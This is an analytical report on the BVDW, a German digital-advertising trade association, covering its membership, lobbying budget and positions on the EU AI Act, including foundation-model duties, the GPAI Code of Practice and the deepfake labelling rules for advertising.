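# The Bundesverband Digitale Wirtschaft (BVDW) and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

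## Whom does the BVDW represent, and how does it lobby on AI?

The Bundesverband Digitale Wirtschaft (BVDW, or German Association for the Digital Economy) is a trade association in Berlin. Its members run digital businesses in Germany or depend on digital technology for what they sell, and many work in online advertising. Since 2021 the association has lobbied in Berlin and Brussels on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The law is called the KI-Verordnung in German.

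The association began on 17 August 1995 as the Deutscher Multimedia Verband (dmmv), according to WikiDP's *German Association for the Digital Economy*, and took its present name later. *The creators of the future*, BVDW's description of itself, lists DMEXCO, a large trade fair for digital marketing, among the association's events. One of the association's managers works on the fair.

### Members and leadership

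Dirk Freytag, the BVDW's president since 2021, founded Contentpass and has spent more than 25 years in advertising technology. His six vice presidents also come from advertising. Two work for companies that sell advertising space, Ad Alliance and Ströer, and two come from agencies, Mediaplus and Digital Changers. One works for Criteo, an advertising technology company, and one for YouTube.

The vice president from YouTube, Moritz Holzgraefe, matters most on AI because YouTube's owner, Google, develops some of the largest AI models. He has held his BVDW post since 2021 and has run YouTube's government affairs for the German-speaking countries, central and eastern Europe and northern Europe since January 2025. He previously headed the Brussels office of the publisher Axel Springer. In its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*,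 2025), Google Germany lists him as one of its eight lobbyists and the BVDW as one of its 28 memberships. The BVDW also names him as a lobbyist.

Google is a BVDW member, and another large American company, Meta, probably is too. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists the BVDW among the eleven memberships of a company that, judging by its lobbyists, appears to be Meta's German arm. Both companies also belong to Bitkom, the larger German digital association, so the BVDW is one of several lobbying channels open to them.

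The BVDW reported in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) that it had 813 members on 29 June 2026. Of these, 562 were companies or other organisations and 251 were individuals. In a survey of members by BVDW (2023), 41 percent of the firms that answered were agencies, 13 percent publishers, 11 percent consultancies and 10 percent marketing technology firms. Only 83 respondents answered that question, so the shares give only a rough idea of the membership.

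### Money, staff and papers

For 2025, the BVDW declared lobbying costs of 370,001 to 380,000 euros and the equivalent of 4.2 full-time lobbying posts. Members paid about 2.45 million euros in dues that year, so lobbying costs equalled roughly 15 percent of dues. The association also earns money from its own business activities. It declared no donations and one public grant of 20,001 to 30,000 euros for a research project on how internet users perceive data risks.

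Ten people lobby for the BVDW, including Freytag, Holzgraefe and the managing director, Carsten Rasner, which explains why the ten account for only 4.2 posts. Timo Weigl, who leads the political work, handled online communication for a parliamentary group in the Bundestag until March 2023.

Bitkom works on another scale, as the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) for that association makes clear:

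| Organisation | Financial year | Lobbying costs (euros) | Full-time posts | Named lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVDW | 2025 | 370,001 to 380,000 | 4.20 | 10 |
| Google Germany | 2024 | 1,190,001 to 1,200,000 | 2.55 | 8 |
| Bitkom | 2024 | 4,980,001 to 4,990,000 | 25.27 | 258 |

Bitkom thus spent about thirteen times as much as the BVDW and had six times the staff. The 258 names overstate the gap because Bitkom's list contains some names twice, including Lutz Mache, whom Google Germany also counts among its own lobbyists. Posts and money are better measures. Google, a BVDW member, spent about three times as much on lobbying in Germany as the association did.

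The BVDW says it spends its money on writing position papers, talking to the parliamentary groups in the Bundestag, holding events where its members meet politicians, and sending statements to members of parliament and ministries. It lobbies only on its own behalf, not for clients.

Two of the nine legislative projects that the BVDW has registered concern the AI Act directly. One is German supervision of the Act, which the KI-MIG bill covers. The BVDW sent the Economics Ministry three pages on this on 12 April 2024. The other is the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend and partly delay the Act. The association sent three pages on it to the Bundestag and the Digital Ministry on 12 December 2025, and six more to the ministry on 8 January 2026. These papers total twelve pages, compared with 43 pages in the four papers it sent between December 2025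 and May 2026 on the parallel proposal to change EU data protection law. In that proposal, the BVDW wants, among other things, a workable legal basis for processing data with AI, and it sent the last of the four papers to the Chancellery and five ministries. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference is consistent with the interests of an association whose members depend on advertising data.

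The oldest paper in the BVDW's entry dates from April 2024, after negotiations on the AI Act had ended. The association's own publications are better evidence for the years when the text was still being negotiated.

### Brussels and the allies

The BVDW employs a head of EU affairs, Daphne van Doorn. Its letterhead includes its EU Transparency Register number, 479540331468-69, as in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über die Transparenz* (2025), a paper on political advertising. The German register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so the 370,001 to 380,000 euros should not be read as a budget for lobbying in Brussels.

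The BVDW is a small national association and gets much of its reach from the federations it joins. It belongs to IAB Europe, the European association of the digital advertising industry, through which national associations address the EU institutions together. Thomas Duhr, the BVDW vice president from Ad Alliance, represents the BVDW there. In Germany, it is a member of the Zentralverband der Deutschen Werbewirtschaft (ZAW), the umbrella federation of German advertising, and of Initiative D21, a network of companies and public bodies concerned with digital society. It also belongs to fragFINN, which runs a search engine for children, and to the Mittelstandsallianz of the BVMW, an association of small and medium-sized firms, with which it issued a joint statement on the AI Act.

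Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the lobbying spending that the digital industry declares in the EU register. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, reported their total as 151 million euros a year, up from 113 million in 2023 and 97 million in 2021. Meta alone spends 10 million, and Microsoft and Apple spend 7 million each. The BVDW's figure in the German register would be about a quarter of one percent of the total. The two registers measure different things, and the campaign groups want tighter rules on lobbying, but no plausible correction would make the BVDW a large spender.

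### Guidelines, an index and surveys

The BVDW has four lobbying posts, so it needs material that others will use. What it has produced includes figures and work on ethics.

The BVDW started with ethics. In 2019 its expert group on AI, with people from several of the association's committees, agreed on eight guidelines. E-3 Magazine's *Digital ethics* reported that Marco Zingler, then a vice president, presented them with the remark that the focus was shifting from what AI can do towards "what it should not be able to do". The main themes were trust through transparency and continuous education, new job profiles to make up for jobs that AI eliminates, and an exchange between business, politics and society. Such guidelines are not legally binding, but they help with lobbying because they let an industry present itself as already working on the problem that a legislator wants to regulate. Zingler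 said that the industry itself had to create the trust on which AI's breakthrough depended.

The numbers came from the KI-Monitor, a report on the state of AI in Germany that the BVDW commissioned from the Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft (IW) in Cologne. IW describes itself as a private economic research institute that stands for a free economic and social order (imprint to Scheufen, Engels and Schmitz, *Ziele, Nutzen-Kosten-Verhältnis und Hemmnisse Künstlicher Intelligenz in der deutschen Wirtschaft*, 2025). The first edition appeared in September 2020 (BVDW, *KI-Monitor 2020*) and the second in August 2021 (BVDW, *KI-Monitor 2021*). The partners had planned an annual report, but the series appears to have ended with the third edition, in 2022.

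At its centre is an index with the year 2019 set at 100. Demary, Goecke and colleagues (2022), in *KI-Monitor 2022*, built it from 14 indicators in three categories:

- Framework conditions: broadband, mentions of AI in Bundestag speeches, computer science graduates, the share of AI in scientific publications, and joint publications by research institutes and companies.
- Business: how firms rate AI, how many use it, and how often it turns up in annual reports, patent applications and job advertisements.
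- Society: how many people know what AI is, the tone of press articles and of tweets about it, and Google searches.

The index averages the percentage changes in each category's indicators since 2019, then adds the mean of the three category averages to 100. In 2022 the averages were −6.11 for framework conditions, +64.66 for business and +7.52 for society, which gives an index of 122. The index was 106.94 in 2020 and 123.22 in 2021, so it fell for the first time in 2022.

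BVDW's *Summary des KI-Monitor 2022* (2022) concludes that business drives AI forward and that policymakers must deliver. It blames the index's fall between 2021 and 2022 mainly on framework conditions, but the figures only weakly support this. Framework conditions lowered the index by 1.33 points, and business lowered it by nearly as much, 1.22 points.

The longer trend is even less reliable. Framework conditions are below their 2019 level largely because the use of AI terms in Bundestag speeches fell from 0.174 to 0.067 per thousand words. The other four indicators rose by almost 8 percent on average. Demary and colleagues suggest that the Bundestag talked less about AI because the debate had moved to other levels, and the AI Act was before the EU institutions by then. Because this shift counts as a decline in the index, the index is a poor measure of whether politics delivers.

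The figure for companies that use AI (10.1 percent in 2019, 21.1 percent in 2021, 18.8 percent in 2022) comes from a survey of industry and closely related services, so it leaves out much of the BVDW's own membership. Demary and colleagues could not rule out that the drop in 2022 only reflected which firms replied. The numbers are also old. Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), based on a different survey, reports that 36 percent of German companies used AI, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

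After presenting its index, the KI-Monitor made policy demands. Some had little to do with what the index measured, such as the call not to levy a wealth tax, in order to support start-up financing. Others bear directly on the AI Act. The KI-Monitor called on lawmakers to create legal certainty, avoid a patchwork of rules, make more data available, and regulate only where the market fails.

In summer 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated in Brussels, the BVDW surveyed 87 decision-makers in its member companies. Of these, 80 percent said that their firm already used AI, most often in marketing. Only 8 percent knew the contents of the AI Act in detail, and 45 percent did not know them at all. In its overview of the results, the BVDW named legal challenges, selected by 56.5 percent, as the greatest obstacle to the use of AI. But when asked what was holding back AI in their own company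 at the time, 67 percent named a lack of staff and 51 percent a lack of time, while 32 percent named uncertainty over legal hurdles. The respondents were also not against rules as such, as 80.5 percent thought that AI regulation should also take account of labelling duties, and 78 percent said the same of copyright.

The BVDW paired this with a poll of about 1,000 private-sector decision-makers by the firm Civey. In the poll, 4.5 percent expected the AI Act to make Europe a leader in AI, and 27 percent expected Europe to fall behind. More than half either did not know the Act or could not judge its effect, so the poll is weak evidence of what German business thought of the law.

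In a consumer study on personalised services, BVDW (2025) reported that over 75 percent of respondents had no objection to sharing personal data if they could see a clear benefit. This finding is useful to the association because it wants looser data rules.

### The AI Act in outline

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal. |
| April 2022 | The European Parliament publishes a draft report, which would add AI that can influence voters or harm children's development to the high-risk list. |
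| June to December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final text in the trilogue. |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the regulation. |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force. |
| February 2025 | The bans on certain AI practices take effect. |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. |
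| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI. |
| 2026 | The EU amends the Act. |

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. A high-risk system is one used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as selecting job applicants, or in certain regulated products. The Act attaches its heaviest duties short of a ban to these systems. It also sorts companies by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. When an agency makes adverts with an image generator, the agency is the deployer and the company that sells the generator is the provider.

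Most BVDW members are probably deployers under the AI Act, since many are agencies and many use AI for marketing. Google, also a member, is a provider. When lawmakers shift a duty from one role to the other, they therefore shift it from some BVDW members to others.

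## What did the BVDW want from the AI Act, and who should answer for foundation models?

The BVDW responded to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act on 6 August 2021, the last day of the public consultation. In its nine-page response, BVDW (2021) supported the goal of safe and lawful AI that respects fundamental rights, and agreed that the law should deal mainly with high-risk systems. But it called a comprehensive law premature because the science and the market were still developing, and doubted that companies could put such a law into practice.

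### One law for every sector

The association wanted the Commission to extend existing laws for particular sectors instead. It argued that AI serves so many purposes that a single law would create legal uncertainty, whereas a health law could settle open questions about AI in medicine. The sector rules would also take precedence over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, by specifying what it requires in each field. Changing AI policy in this way would therefore have changed data protection law as well.

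Someone who accepts a risk-based law has no obvious need for sector laws as well, because a list of high-risk uses already treats selecting job applicants differently from recommending songs. More than half of the BVDW's response concerns how to improve the single law, so it may have expected to lose the argument for sector laws.

The BVDW did lose, as the final Act covers all sectors, apart from some products, such as cars and aircraft, that it leaves largely to their own laws. The Commission's proposal already contained that exception. The BVDW no longer contests the point. Its June 2025 paper on the Commission's Apply AI strategy for spreading the use of AI called the Act the central basis for using AI in the right framework (BVDW, 2025). That October, its *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2025) counted a uniform legal framework among the strengths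 of the German implementing bill. This is weak evidence of a change of mind, because a lobby gains little by attacking the form of a law already in force.

### What counts as AI

The Commission had defined an AI system as software that is built with a technique from an annexed list and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people. The list included machine learning, logic-based approaches and statistical approaches. The BVDW objected that this definition would cover almost any software that uses statistics. It said that the typical dangers of AI came mainly from self-learning systems, and that the law should name the features that make something AI.

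KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI Association, shared the complaint, warning in June 2023 that Parliament's version of the definition could cover even rule-based spreadsheet programs.

Article 3 of the final Act defines AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and no longer relies on a list of techniques. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the negotiators based this definition on the OECD's. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that calculates average sales is therefore much less likely to count as AI than it was under the proposal.

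The BVDW got much of what it wanted on the definition of AI. Under Article 3, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that never learns after that can still count as AI. Logic-based systems also remain covered if they infer. The German AI Association was still unhappy with the definition in January 2024.

### Risk, documentation and sandboxes

The BVDW's central argument was that the risks of AI come from how and under what conditions it is used, not from the technology, and that the law should therefore regulate effects. The association complained, for example, that the proposal classed all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which could include smart meters that help save energy.

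The example is poor because the Commission's list covered only safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and a meter that measures a household's consumption is hardly one. More generally, the list already sorted systems by use, so the proposal followed the BVDW's principle more closely than the BVDW acknowledged.

The association had a stronger case when it argued that the entries on the list were too broad and that the one on employment, for example, might cover job adverts. The negotiators later narrowed the high-risk category. A system for a listed use does not count as high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves the quality of human work, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 November 2023* (2023). Systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

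The BVDW wanted companies to document a system's possible effects after the fact, based on how people actually use it. It opposed applying stricter documentation requirements for data quality and robustness in advance to the development of an algorithm. It also wanted developers to be free to make mistakes in testing, without too many prior demands for "error-free" data.

The Act rejects the main demand, with good reason, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market. If a recruitment system discriminates, it harms applicants from the first day, and a developer who kept no record of the training data may be unable to reconstruct it later. The Act does more to meet the smaller demands. The final Article 10 requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", small firms may document in a simplified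 form, and research and development before a system reaches the market is largely exempt. These rules may matter little to the typical BVDW member, since the association itself described digital marketing as low-risk.

Its last major objection concerned sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The BVDW argued that a temporary sandbox does not justify an investment, because a product has to prove itself on the market under real conditions. The final Act kept the sandboxes but also lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside them, which met part of this objection. In March 2026, the BVDW welcomed both real-world testing and the sandboxes it had earlier criticised in its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine digitale Omnibus-Verordnung über KI* (2026).

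### The joint statement of October 2023

The 2021 response does not discuss foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that others build on. The Commission's proposal barely discussed them either. Bitkom (2023) noted in an October 2023 position paper that the proposal did not explicitly mention general-purpose AI, and that only a recital dealt with cooperation between suppliers of pre-trained models and the firms that use them. The debate grew quickly at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

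The Council and Parliament proposed different ways to fill the gap. The Council wanted providers of general-purpose systems to meet the duties for high-risk systems if others might use their systems for high-risk purposes, but only to the extent set by a later implementing act. A provider could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Parliament wanted duties on foundation models themselves. Their providers would have to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, evaluate each model throughout its life, register it in an EU database and keep its documentation for ten years.

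On 4 October 2023, during the trilogue, the BVDW and its partner BVMW called for a deal on foundation models before the 2024 European election, in a statement carried by Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023). They argued that failure to reach one would create great uncertainty and make AI unattractive to many small and medium-sized firms. They also opposed shifting responsibility one-sidedly onto firms further down the value chain, and wanted an evaluation after the deal to keep up with the technology. Dirk Freytag, the BVDW's president, said that AI had to spread through the whole economy and that this required a fair division of duties along the entire value chain.

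The BVDW had gone from calling the law premature to calling for it urgently. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the alternative to the Act had changed. In 2021 it was a set of sector laws, and two years later it was a long period in which nobody knew what the rules would be.

The position on responsibility is harder to reconcile with the earlier paper. If risk comes only from use, the duties belong with the firm that chooses the use, and with foundation models this is usually a downstream firm. Documentation after deployment would also fall to downstream firms. The developer of a language model does not know that an insurer will use it to sort claims, so the insurer, or whoever builds its system, would have to document that use. The BVDW's 2021 principles, applied to foundation models, produce much of the burden that it opposed in 2023.

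One passage in the 2021 response comes closer to the later concern. The BVDW asked that a company that adapts its base software for different customers should not face the same duties each time, provided the architecture and purpose stay the same. But this request was about repeated paperwork, not how two companies should divide their duties. The BVDW even listed Article 13 among the provisions it wanted to make less burdensome, describing it as a rule on record-keeping. In the Commission's proposal, Article 13 required providers of high-risk systems to inform their users, while Article 12 covered records, so the association may have cited the wrong number. Either way, it did not ask in 2021 for more information from the makers of AI.

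The BVDW's membership explains much of the change. Many members are agencies, which mostly depend on models built by others. Once ChatGPT had made such models a normal tool, a rule that left all duties with the user would have burdened these members directly. Consistent with this, the BVDW wrote in a June 2025 paper that Europe does not need to build the largest general-purpose model and should aim to be world champion in applying AI.

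Membership does not fully explain the BVDW's position, however. Google is also a member, and the BVMW, which represents smaller firms, co-signed the statement. The text is also vague enough for nearly everyone to accept. It never specifies which duties a model's developer should carry, so a large developer could endorse a "fair" division as easily as an agency could. Outsiders cannot tell whether the vagueness reflects a compromise among members or just the brevity of a press statement.

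### "Mandatory self-regulation"

In November 2023, a dispute over the rules for foundation models nearly stopped the AI Act from passing. Spain, which chaired the Council, had proposed stricter requirements for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy rejected the proposal under pressure from their domestic AI companies (Taylor Wessing, 2023).

The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines, Agence Europe reported. There would be no sanctions at first. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* says the rules would bind only companies that signed up to them, which would make joining voluntary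 despite the word "mandatory".

Their reasoning was close to the BVDW's in 2021. The governments wrote, in a passage quoted by TechInformed, that the inherent risks "lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. The BVDW's October 2023 statement takes no position on such a plan, which did not yet exist in this form. However, it refers to regulating foundation models, while the three governments opposed statutory rules for them.

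Bitkom backed the governments. Its best argument, made in the October position paper, was that a foundation model's provider cannot assess the risks properly because it does not know what others will build on the model. A developer could use the same model for a skin cancer detector, which has to take account of skin colour because it affects the risk of cancer, or for a recruitment tool, which must ignore it. In November, Bitkom added in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that tiered rules would be based on a model's size, which does not measure risk, and called for putting thoroughness before speed. The day before the final talks, it warned in *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023) that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

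The skin cancer example is a good argument against requiring providers to foresee every use, but a weak one against duties that do not depend on the use, such as protecting a model from theft, testing whether it helps with cyberattacks, or telling customers what it cannot do. Bitkom itself accepted some of these duties, since it wanted providers to supply technical documentation and instructions to the firms that deploy their systems.

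The German AI Association (2023), whose members include both developers and users of models, took a more mixed position. It agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, and it opposed tiers based on the computing power used in training. But it wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for model developers and the burden shared along the value chain. Without documentation, it argued, a downstream firm faces a liability risk it cannot manage. Customers would then turn to the few developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs, who would gain still more market power. This argument supports the BVDW's position better than the BVDW and BVMW's own statement does.

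The German associations disagreed least about whether developers should inform downstream firms. Bitkom and the German AI Association both wanted this, and the BVDW's call for a fair division of responsibility suggests that it did too. On speed, the BVDW was closer to DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of industry and commerce, than to Bitkom. The BVDW and DIHK both called for a quick agreement.

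The deal of December 2023 kept the tiered approach and the duties on models themselves. All providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models got transparency duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" got stricter ones (German AI Association, 2023). Bitkom (2023) said that the compromise went too far on generative AI. When the German government's approval seemed uncertain in January 2024, KI Bundesverband (2024) asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage than the Act itself. The BVDW and BVMW had made much the same argument in October.

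### An agency builds a chatbot

Suppose that a small agency in Hamburg builds a customer service chatbot on a large American company's model and sells it to an online shop under the agency's own name. The Act gives each of them a different role:

| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a GPAI model | Article 53: technical documentation for the authorities, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Article 54: an authorised representative in the EU. Article 55, only if the model poses systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. |
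| Agency | Provider of an AI system | Article 50: design the chatbot so that customers learn they are dealing with AI. |
| Online shop | Deployer | Few duties under the Act for an ordinary chatbot. |

The agency is a provider here because it sells an AI system rather than just using one. If the shop commissions the chatbot and runs it under its own name, the shop may be the provider instead.

What the developer owes the agency is in Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII. The information has to let the agency understand what the model can and cannot do and meet its own duties under the Act. It includes:

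- the tasks for which the developer intends the model, and its acceptable use policy;
- the licence, the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the formats of inputs and outputs and their maximum size;
- the technical means for building the model into another system;
- where relevant, the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected them.

The developer may protect its trade secrets. It doesn't have to give the agency any of this information if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. An agency that picks an open model to save money may therefore have less information about it.

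Articles 53 to 55 also do not make the developer responsible for what the chatbot tells a customer. If it invents a discount, the agency and the shop have to resolve the matter under their contract and other law. If the agency turns the chatbot into a tool that screens job applicants, the agency takes on the duties for a high-risk system and needs the developer's documentation far more to meet them.

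Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on the agency's own examples, could in principle make the agency a model provider too. In its June 2025 paper, the BVDW named guidance on fine-tuning as a way to reduce uncertainty. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission set an indicative threshold for becoming a provider, which is fine-tuning with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A small agency fine-tuning a large model will not come near that threshold.

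The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027, as Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. If the agency builds on an older model, it may have to wait for its information. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

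The agency can also file its own complaint with the Commission, which has opened a channel for downstream providers who believe that a model's provider is breaching Articles 53 to 55 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). For a firm with a handful of staff, a complaint is more realistic than suing one of the world's largest companies.

This division is fairly close to what the BVDW and BVMW asked for in 2023. The developer has its own duties and must inform the agency, and the agency is responsible for the product it designed. However, an agency may not be able to do much with a document about parameters and data sources.

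### The GPAI Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the GPAI Code of Practice fills in the detail. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version on 10 July 2025 and says that thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of GPAI models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few that offer the most advanced ones.

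Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) cautions that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The BVDW appears to have published neither a submission on the GPAI Code nor a reaction to it. Its Apply AI paper, published five weeks before the final Code, does not mention it. The "Code of Practice" mentioned in the BVDW's later papers on the Digital Omnibus is a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

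Other German associations did respond. In March 2025 the BDI, the federation of German industry, criticized a draft of the code. Its *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) objected to costly reporting and compliance requirements, especially for industrial uses of AI, and said that the draft threatened innovation and investment without giving adequate guidance on the Act.

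Bitkom (2025) judged the final version more favorably. It saw a chance for legal certainty and found the code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the text of the law. It also liked that the safety rules set goals and leave the methods to the provider. It mainly criticized the duty on providers of very powerful models to keep looking for any harm that a model could conceivably cause. Bitkom argued that this duty creates new legal uncertainty because there are often hardly any established methods for identifying and assessing risks to fundamental rights and society. It also objected to new paperwork, for example on complaints from rights holders.

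## What does the BVDW want for advertising, AI-generated content and training data?

In its 2021 response, the BVDW warned that the high-risk category for employment might cover recruitment campaigns, with serious consequences for German advertisers and publishers in that business. It also feared that websites would have to display a notice whenever AI helped match adverts to their pages.

### Job adverts and page classification

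The association had reason to worry about job adverts, since the Commission's proposal named advertising vacancies among the high-risk uses of AI in recruitment. The final Act narrows this to placing "targeted job advertisements". Software that only helps write a job advert is therefore less likely to count as high-risk than software that decides who sees it.

The BVDW had asked for a clearer and narrower entry. It got a clearer one, but one that covers targeted adverts. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks will rarely help, because it never applies to systems that profile people, and targeting usually depends on profiles. A job advert for engineers that appears on an engineering website because of the page's subject is more likely to be exempt.

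There is a good case for the rule. If a system learns that men click more often on adverts for technician jobs, it may stop showing them to women. Women who don't see the adverts don't apply, so they have no rejection to complain about. The rule does not apply yet because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, according to the law-firm alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Some software reads a web page and picks a suitable advert, such as one for tyres beside a review of a family car. The BVDW thought Article 52 of the proposal might require the website to announce this in advance. It called such a notice impracticable and outside Article 52's purpose, and asked the Commission to rule it out.

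The proposal gave little reason for this fear. The paragraphs that the BVDW quoted covered systems that interact with people, recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric data, and software that analyses a car review does none of these things. The final version, Article 50, contains no exclusion for advertising, but its first paragraph covers only systems that interact "directly" with people. The European Commission considers in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that recommender systems in principle do not interact directly with them. The same reasoning should apply to page classification. A billboard whose camera estimates the age of passers-by would still need a notice, because Article 50 applies to biometric categorisation whether or not it is high-risk.

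### An advert with a person who does not exist

Generative AI has since made Article 50 far more important to the BVDW's members. Suppose a skincare company commissions a video advert from an agency. The agency uses a commercial video generator to create a realistic but fictional woman who tries a face cream and praises it.

The provider of the generator has to mark the video in a form that software can read. It may use a watermark, metadata or another technique, alone or in combination, as long as the result is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. It also has to give viewers a way to check whether AI produced the video. A provider that builds its tool on another company's model may rely on that company's marking technique but remains responsible if the technique doesn't meet these requirements.

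If the video is a deepfake, the agency has a different duty, which is to tell viewers that AI generated or manipulated it. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label without any special tool by the time they first encounter the video. Neither the invisible mark nor a sentence in the terms of use is enough. The European Commission also expects the agency to take proportionate steps, for example in its contracts, to make sure the websites running the advert display the label.

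The skincare company may have no duty under Article 50. In the Commission's view, a company that commissions an advert without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and neither is a website that only shows the finished advert. The duty to label therefore often falls on agencies, which were the largest group in the BVDW's 2023 survey of its members. A client that insists on an AI-generated model and directs how the agency creates it might also become a deployer.

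Fines for breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the limit, so an agency with a turnover of two million euros can be fined at most 60,000 euros.

### What counts as a deepfake

Whether the agency needs a label depends largely on the word "existing" in the Act's definition of a deepfake. The definition covers pictures, sound or video that AI has made or altered, if they resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and people would wrongly take them for authentic or truthful. The woman in the advert does not exist, which suggests that she cannot make it a deepfake. The BVDW still complained in March 2026 that the definition was very broad, and it was waiting for the Commission's guidelines to make the term workable.

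The guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, broadened the term. The European Commission considers it enough for the content to resemble someone or something that exists, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. The invented woman meets this test, while a dragon does not. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, a trade association's notice to its members, lists plausibly existing subjects among the extensions the Commission made after its draft.

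This reading does not fit the text well. If a person who could exist counts as an existing person, the word "existing" excludes little except fantasy, and lawmakers who wanted that result could have written "realistic". The Commission argues from the purpose of the rule, which is to reduce deception. A viewer who takes the woman for a satisfied customer has a false belief about the cream whether or not a real person looks like her. That is a good reason to have such a rule, but it gives less support for reading the rule into this definition. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union may eventually have to settle the question.

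The content must also falsely appear authentic or truthful. The agency need not intend to deceive anyone. It has to consider the context and the audience it can foresee, including children and older people, who may be easier to mislead. The Commission's examples from advertising show where it draws the line:

| Advert | Deepfake? |
|---|---|
| An AI-generated depiction of a celebrity influencer promotes something | Yes |
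| An AI-generated image makes a product look better than it is | Yes |
| A real car stands in an AI-generated landscape, and nothing misleads buyers about the car | No |
| Mice argue in human language about the best cheese | No |
| AI corrects the colours of a product photograph or extends its background | Usually not |

A label does not rescue the flattering product image if it breaks the law on misleading advertising, which applies separately.

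Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional fall under a lighter rule and need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. The Commission accepts that some adverts could qualify, but not content that is recognisably and exclusively commercial. Among its examples of content that does not qualify is a video devoted to a sponsored product's functions, in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests the product. The face cream advert is nearly identical, so it would need the ordinary label.

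The labelling rules are looser for written content. Advertising copy and product descriptions need no label from the deployer unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A publisher can also leave the label off an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility. The BVDW's publishers can therefore avoid many labels through work that an editor should do anyway. An agency can't avoid labelling the video by having a person approve it.

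### The request for more time

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed giving six more months to providers whose generative systems were already on the market, but no extra time to deployers. On 12 March 2026 the BVDW asked the EU to postpone all transparency duties for both providers and deployers of generative AI until 2 February 2027 or six months after the code of practice on labelling was completed, whichever came later.

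The association argued that deployers needed time most, because they had to adapt complex technical processes along whole value chains. It also argued that a delay would not reduce protection. Clear standards, it said, would lead to uniform labels and prevent overlabelling, which causes "banner or logo fatigue" and confuses consumers more than it protects them.

The EU granted less than the Commission had proposed:

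| Duty | Commission's proposal | BVDW's demand | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider marks output of a system already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 or later | 2 December 2026 |
| Provider marks output of a new system | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 or later | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer labels deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 or later | 2 August 2026 |

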